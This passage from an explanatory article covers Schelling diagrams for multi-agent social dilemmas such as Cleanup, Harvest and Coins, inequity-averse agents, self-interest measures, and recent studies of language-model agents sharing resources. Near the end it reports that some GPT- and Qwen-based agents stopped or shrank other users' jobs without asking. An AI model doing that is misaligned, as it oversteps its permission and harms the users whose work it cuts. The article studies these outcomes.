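| Hughes and colleagues (2018) | Agents unable to clean | Probably higher |
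| *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) | Agents that wait for apples | Not lower |
| *SocialJax* (2025) | Agents trained on their own reward | About the same |
| *OpenSocialJax* (2026) | GPT-6-Luna told to care only about its own score | Higher |

The 2018 entry relies partly on *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which reprints the diagrams and states that even exploited agents earn more than they would if everyone defected. This is weak evidence about fear, because an exploited agent may have other cooperators alongside it.

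The rules of the game are better evidence. In the 2018 and 2024 versions, the river starts too dirty for apples to grow, so a group that never cleans earns nothing and D(0) is zero. A lone cleaner cannot earn less than zero unless it is involved in a fine, and the 2024 version has no fines. Fear is therefore impossible in the 2024 version and unlikely in the 2018 version. Because the rules nearly guarantee that these diagrams agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the method is reliable. The 2026 result is more informative because its defectors were free to clean.

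In *SocialJax*, there is no fear because the curves start at the same payoff. If apples need three cleaners, an agent earns nothing whether it is the only cleaner or one of five free-riders. But no agent gains by being the first to clean either, so a group can remain stuck with nobody cleaning. In OpenCleanup, however, the first cleaner is better off.

The lone cleaner's payoff also depends on how it divides its time. The 2024 version has four agents on an 8 × 8 map, and an agent must stand on the waste to remove it. In one training run, a single agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples. That policy gives C(0) = 0, while one that cleans and then harvests can earn more.

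The two papers disagree more clearly about Harvest. When all the others cooperate, *SocialJax* reports that cooperating earns an agent more reward than defecting, while *OpenSocialJax* reports the opposite. The rules differ somewhat, since in OpenHarvest a tree regrows a rotted apple regardless of what is nearby. The agents differ more, because the cooperators in *SocialJax* had learned through training to leave enough apples in each patch.

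Coins is a two-player game in which a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. The 2024 paper finds both fear and greed. *SocialJax* finds fear, but reports that an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator. That is odd, because an agent loses only time by taking the other player's coins, so one that took every coin it could conveniently reach should earn at least as much as one that left the other player's coins alone. The selfishly trained agents were probably not playing as well as they could have with a partner unlike those they had trained with.

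*SocialJax* also classifies its games by their rules, and two of its diagrams do not match these classifications. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or join one to three others in mining gold for 8 each. The paper lists this as a Stag Hunt, where one would expect fear, but the diagram mainly shows greed because the trained cooperators leave the iron for a defector. The paper lists Mushrooms as Chicken, but the diagram for that game shows fear.

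### Does a diagram prove that a game is a dilemma?

Hughes and colleagues wrote that their diagrams "prove that our environments are indeed social dilemmas". This is close to correct under their own definition, which names the two sets of policies, because payoffs measured from those policies are the evidence it requires. Doubts remain about sampling error and whether the tested policies are typical of their sets. But the quoted claim is about the environments, and the same environment can give a different diagram with other policies, as happened with the taggers at 500 and 3,000 episodes.

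The restrictions produce policies that any agent in the original game could follow. An unrestricted agent can also leave the river uncleaned or walk past the last apples in a patch. The payoffs therefore describe options open to one agent, not just differences between two kinds of agent, even though an agent barred from cleaning arguably does not choose to defect.

A more serious problem is that the chosen policies may not be the best of their kind, which makes some conclusions safer than others. If a lone defector earns more than it would by cooperating, that one example is enough to show that mutual cooperation with those policies is not an equilibrium. If the defector earns less, a better defecting policy might still earn more, as Coins suggests. Similarly, if defection is dominant on the diagram, it beats only the one cooperative policy plotted, so universal defection may not be an equilibrium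 once agents can use any policy.

Training unrestricted agents gives a partial check. In *SocialJax*, agents that each pursued their own reward had a mean return of 0 in Cleanup, against 970 for agents that shared all rewards equally. In the open version of Harvest, the figures were 67 and 420. This suggests that self-interest lowers returns even when nobody builds defectors by hand. But low returns can also come from difficulty in learning. Equal sharing removes every conflict of interest, yet Cleanup agents earned much more, 1,780, when each gave another agent's reward half the weight of its own. With fully shared rewards, it is harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and it can benefit from the others' work while doing little itself.

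## Using the diagram to design cooperation, and where its assumptions fail

A diagram that shows why agents fail to cooperate also narrows down what might help. Schelling distinguished two kinds of problem. In the first, the better outcome sustains itself once people reach it or confidently expect it. The second needs coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's. If a game has fear but no greed, mutual cooperation sustains itself, so people may need only an assurance that enough others will cooperate. If it has greed, cooperation needs a reward or a penalty. The minimum viable coalition, k, is the number of people an organiser must sign up before any of them benefits.

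A refund is one kind of assurance. In the earlier example of a project worth 10 to each of five people if at least three contribute 3 each, suppose the organiser returns the money whenever fewer than three contribute. C(0) and C(1) then rise from −3 to 0, equal to D(0) and D(1), which removes the fear. The refund doesn't remove the greed, because a person who sees three others contribute still gets 10 by holding back and only 7 by contributing.

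In the contribution game with the tripled pot, keeping the money pays 4 more than contributing at every x. Either a penalty of 5 for keeping it or a bonus of 5 for contributing makes contributing dominant. Both produce the same gap between the curves, but the bonus costs the organiser 25 when everyone contributes, while the penalty costs nothing if the threat is believable.

Players can also arrange the payments among themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, and every model defected when the game was played once. In its three-player public goods game, C(x) is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for x = 0, 1 and 2, and D(x) is 1, 1.5 and 2. A contract under which each defector pays 0.6, split between the other two players, would turn the gain of 0.5 from defecting into a loss of 0.1. Contracts were among the most effective remedies tested,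 along with mediators, third parties that choose for players who delegate to them.

Some remedies must stay in place for cooperation to last. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) let a planning agent learn how to reward and punish other learning agents. In some games, cooperation lasted after they switched the planner off, while others needed continuing intervention, though less of it over time. The curves suggest that, without the planner, cooperation should last in a Stag Hunt, where it is already an equilibrium, and break down in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) plots how such a planner changes the levels of fear and greed over 4,000 episodes of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in effect tracking the gap at each end of the diagram.

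Researchers also use the diagram to check that two versions of a game pose the same problem. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) compares people with learning agents in two versions of a game with different settings, and uses Schelling diagrams to help confirm that both are social dilemmas.

A remedy can change the payoffs in ways its designer did not intend. Schelling mentioned boys who would not choose to rent a tuxedo for the school prom but liked the idea of being forced to wear one. His curves assume that payoffs depend only on what people choose, not on how they came to choose it.

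### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues changed the agents and left the rules of the game alone. Their agents are averse to inequity, according to a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If player i receives a reward $r_i$ in a group of N, its utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

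The α term is envy, a player's loss for each other player who is ahead of them, and the β term is guilt, their loss for each other player who is behind them.

In the contribution game, someone who keeps the money always earns 10 more than each contributor. With β = 0.5, guilt lowers the curve for keeping the money by 0.5 × 10 × x/4, or 1.25x. Contributors feel no guilt, because nobody earns less than they do.

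| Other players who contribute (x) | C(x) | D(x) | D(x) with guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 14.75 |
| 2 | 18 | 22 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 28 | 24.25 |
| 4 | 30 | 34 | 29 |

Guilt removes the greed but not the fear, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Any β above 0.4 reverses the order of the curves at the right end, but no β changes the left end, because a defector among defectors earns no more than the others. Envy alone makes things worse, since it lowers a lone contributor's utility from 6 to 6 − 10α. It can help only if envious players can punish.

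Hughes and colleagues ran both kinds of agent in groups of five. In Cleanup, in groups of only guilty agents, two agents came to consistently clean large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. Guilt had to be widespread to work, because it lowers the payoff from defecting only for the agents that have it, and any others can exploit them.

In Harvest, one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the orchard going, because it fined agents that took too many apples. A fine lowers the payoff from defecting whether or not the defector has a conscience. The best envy weight was 5, so in a group of five an agent loses 1.25 at every step for each unit by which another is ahead. If one rival leads by 10, the envious agent loses 12.5 per step, and it can wipe out the lead by giving up 1 to impose a fine. However, the group lost a great deal of reward to fines.

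Each emotion helped much less in the other game. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, where inequality depends on the rapidly changing arrangement of apples and is a noisy measure of restraint. Envy did not help in Cleanup, since fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit of inequity aversion disappeared. This supports their view that inequity aversion works as an early warning, giving an agent an immediate reason to avoid behaviour whose real harm comes much later.

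### Do the redrawn curves explain the results?

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues explained the early warning by redrawing the short-term diagram, in which C is flat at c and D is flat at a higher value d. In a large group with x cooperators, the average payoff is d − (d − c)x/N. If guilt subtracts w times a defector's lead over this average, the curves become

$$C(x) = c, \qquad D(x) = d - w(d-c)\frac{x}{N}.$$

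Cooperation is worthwhile once x exceeds N/w. Since x cannot exceed N, w must be greater than 1. The exact formula for a small group replaces N with N − 1 and gives the same condition.

But the best guilt weight in the experiments was 0.05, which puts the crossing at 20N, or 100 cooperators in a group of five. The problem is easy to miss because the appendix swaps the letters, using α for guilt and β for envy. A reader who uses α = 5 from the main text will put the crossing at N/5.

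The smoothing of rewards might close the gap. Players in these games collect apples at different moments, so the agents compare running totals that fade with time:

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + r_t.$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. If one agent is ahead by g at every step, the difference between the totals grows towards g/(1 − γλ). The effective guilt weight is therefore 0.05/(1 − γλ), which exceeds 1 only if γλ exceeds 0.95. With γλ = 0.975, for example, it would approach 2 and would pass 1 after 28 steps, early in a 1,000-step episode of Harvest. The paper gives no value for γ or λ, so readers can't tell whether the smoothing is enough to make the argument work.

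A weight below 1 can also be enough over longer periods, because a cooperator then gets back part of what it gives up. That is why 0.4 is enough in the contribution game. For 0.05 to be enough, a cooperator would have to get back nearly all of what it gives up. Learning agents may also respond to a change that is too small to move an equilibrium, and a Schelling diagram would not show that response.

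The argument for envy combines envy with the fines it provokes. It subtracts β_C(d − c)(1 − x/N) from a cooperator's payoff and β_D(d − c)(1 − x/N) from a defector's, with β_D larger than β_C. Cooperation then pays when

$$x < N\left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta_D - \beta_C}\right),$$

so the two coefficients must differ by more than 1. If they differ by 2, the curves cross where half the group cooperates. This is Chicken, with the fear gone and the greed still there, whereas guilt left a Stag Hunt.

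This analysis depends on defectors receiving more of the fines. Hughes and colleagues assumed this and gave two reasons: behaviour that avoids the punishing agent may itself be cooperative, and punishers avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation. The formula is least believable at the left end of the diagram, where it subtracts the most, because if everyone defects and earns the same, nobody has reason to envy the others. In the experiment, envy was built into one agent, so there was always a potential punisher.

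### One number for the whole conflict

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* measures how much reward agents would have to exchange to make cooperation worthwhile. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1. The self-interest level s* is the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate.

In the contribution game, a player who switches to contributing loses 4, and the other four gain 24 between them. If s is the share of their own reward that each player keeps, the exchange changes the contributor's reward by −4s + 24(1 − s)/4, or 6 − 10s, which is positive when s is below 0.6. Each player can therefore keep up to 60 percent of their reward and has to give about 10 percent to each of the others. This limit reflects how a player's choice affects everyone else, which the gap between the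 curves does not.

The researchers estimated the level for games with seven agents. They first trained each agent on its own reward, then lowered s in stages until the group's total reward was no longer significantly below the best they had measured. The level was between 0.29 and 0.33 for their version of Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. At s = 0.25, an agent values another agent's apple half as much as its own. The Harvest result is clear, since the average total rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. The Cleanup result is less clear, because the researchers ruled out 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06. Under the more common threshold of 0.05, the two estimates would have been the same.

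Schelling diagrams drawn afterwards as a check proved useful for a game called Externality Mushrooms, where exchanging rewards did not help. The game looks like a dilemma because red mushrooms reward only the eater and green ones reward everyone. The diagram showed that agents generally did better by cooperating, though total reward was highest with one defector. Eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, so the eater benefits later when others eat those.

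The single number doesn't show which kind of problem the agents face. The table uses the two-player payoffs from Leibo and colleagues. In its middle column, cooperation must be the better choice whatever the other player does. The last column gives the selfishness level, a related measure that *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) applied to such games. It is the smallest weight that players must put on the group's total payoff, on top of their own, for the best outcome to be an equilibrium.

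| Game | Self-interest level | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 2/3 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2/3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Stag Hunt and Chicken have the same self-interest level, although one has only fear and the other only greed. The selfishness level distinguishes them, but it is zero for every Stag Hunt because it measures only whether mutual cooperation is stable, not whether players can reach it. Neither number gives k or shows which agents do the work. In Cleanup, for example, after training with exchanged rewards, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples and got its reward from its share of what the others picked.

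### Players who differ

When Schelling let players differ, he gave everyone the same D curve and ranked them by the height of their C curves. In one of his drawings, the 30 percent of players who lose least by cooperating can form a coalition that benefits all its members. The coalition can grow to include about 90 percent of players, but the last 10 percent never gain by joining.

Schelling also drew a curve showing how many people would prefer to cooperate given how many already do. Suppose that five people will cooperate if at least 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others do, respectively. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all five cooperate. If the second person instead waits for two others, the first is left cooperating alone. A diagram that averaged the five people's payoffs could look almost the same in both cases.

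Inequity aversion can make defection more attractive when players differ. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, gave the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, they serve 1 and 6 years. If only the prisoner with the conviction defects, they serve 3 and 5. Defecting saves that prisoner one year and cuts the gap between them from five years to two. With an envy weight of α, the gain from defecting therefore grows from 1 to 1 + 3α. To fix this, Demir and colleagues place each player's reward on a scale from that player's worst outcome to their best before comparing players. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both prisoners, so neither envies the other.

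They also drew separate curves for each player, which soon becomes laborious in larger groups. If two of five players have one set of payoffs and three have another, there are 12 combinations to test instead of six.

### A third option

Adding an option can remove an equilibrium that looks stable on a two-curve diagram. In the earlier game, with C(x) = 5 + 4x and D(x) = 10 + 2x, five players can get stuck with everyone defecting. Suppose they can also choose a half-measure that helps others as much as cooperation does and yields M(x) = 11 + 2x, where x now counts the other players who choose either C or M. The half-measure always yields 1 more than defecting, so nobody defects. With four others helping, each player then prefers full cooperation, which yields 21 rather than the half-measure's 19. Schelling drew a similar case, in which the middle option moves people from defection to cooperation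 and nobody chooses it in the end. He warned that cases with three options are richer than the two-option analysis and do not simply follow from it.

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents have a third option: cooperate and also fine defectors. Each fine lowers the punisher's own payoff by 1, so cooperators can free-ride by leaving the fining to others. A diagram that puts both kinds of cooperator on one curve doesn't show this second dilemma.

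### Timing, communication and learning

Schelling's equilibria are only "potential" because the curves leave out the order and timing of choices, what people know about one another, bargaining, custom and much else. For example, when the same players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can become an equilibrium because players can respond to what happened before, but the curves for a single round stay the same. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition helped language models cooperate, but that much of the effect disappeared when the models' partners kept changing. One could draw a new diagram in which each choice is a strategy for the whole series of rounds, but the result would depend on the strategies selected.

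Learning can also change the curves themselves, as it did for the taggers that Perolat and colleagues studied. Redrawing the diagram during training shows the incentives at each moment but not where learning will lead, because each drawing holds the policies fixed.

### Language models that share resources

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warned in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents can produce poor results for everyone when each acts rationally for its own user. *OpenSocialJax* draws Schelling diagrams for such agents, but much of the recent work measures group results instead.

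*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each user has a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget too small to run all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30 percent of the best achievable value, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator.

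The paper's main text has no payoff curves, but the experiment could supply them. Researchers could tell some agents to give way to more valuable jobs and the rest to serve only their own user, then plot how well each group's users do. Because the users have different jobs, a four-user scenario would need all 16 combinations of instructions. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as defecting. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, which looks like defection, yet episodes where this happened usually had higher group scores. Tagging in Perolat and colleagues' orchard raised the same difficulty.

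Such curves could also suggest the wrong remedy, because many of the failures had little to do with incentives. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In another setting, agents placed a shared order or booking, and one user had made a special request. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, which changed what the agents knew but not their payoffs. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of plain reruns.

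Schelling imagined a radio announcer who exaggerates the danger of driving after a blizzard. Enough people stay at home to keep the roads clear, at least until listeners learn to discount the warnings. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) examines a similar choice between roads. After a shared warning, the main group of language-model agents kept avoiding the emptier road, which left them worse off. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had an average travel time below 60 minutes, but no agent did. The researchers attributed this to identical models reacting to identical information. When agents made up a large share of a mixed group, they also had higher costs than the people, a difference that a single pair of curves would hide.

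*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tests the effect of identical information more directly. Nine agents shared a resource, and their prompts contained either the same number for everyone in a group or a different number for each agent. With one of OpenAI's Sol models, 160 of 216 requests went to option A when the numbers were the same and 158 when they differed. No group completed all eight jobs when the numbers were the same, but nine of the 24 groups did when they differed. The overall rate of choosing A was nearly the same, but the results differed because the choices were spread differently across groups. Predicting how a group will do therefore requires knowing how often each number of cooperators occurs, which a Schelling diagram doesn't show.
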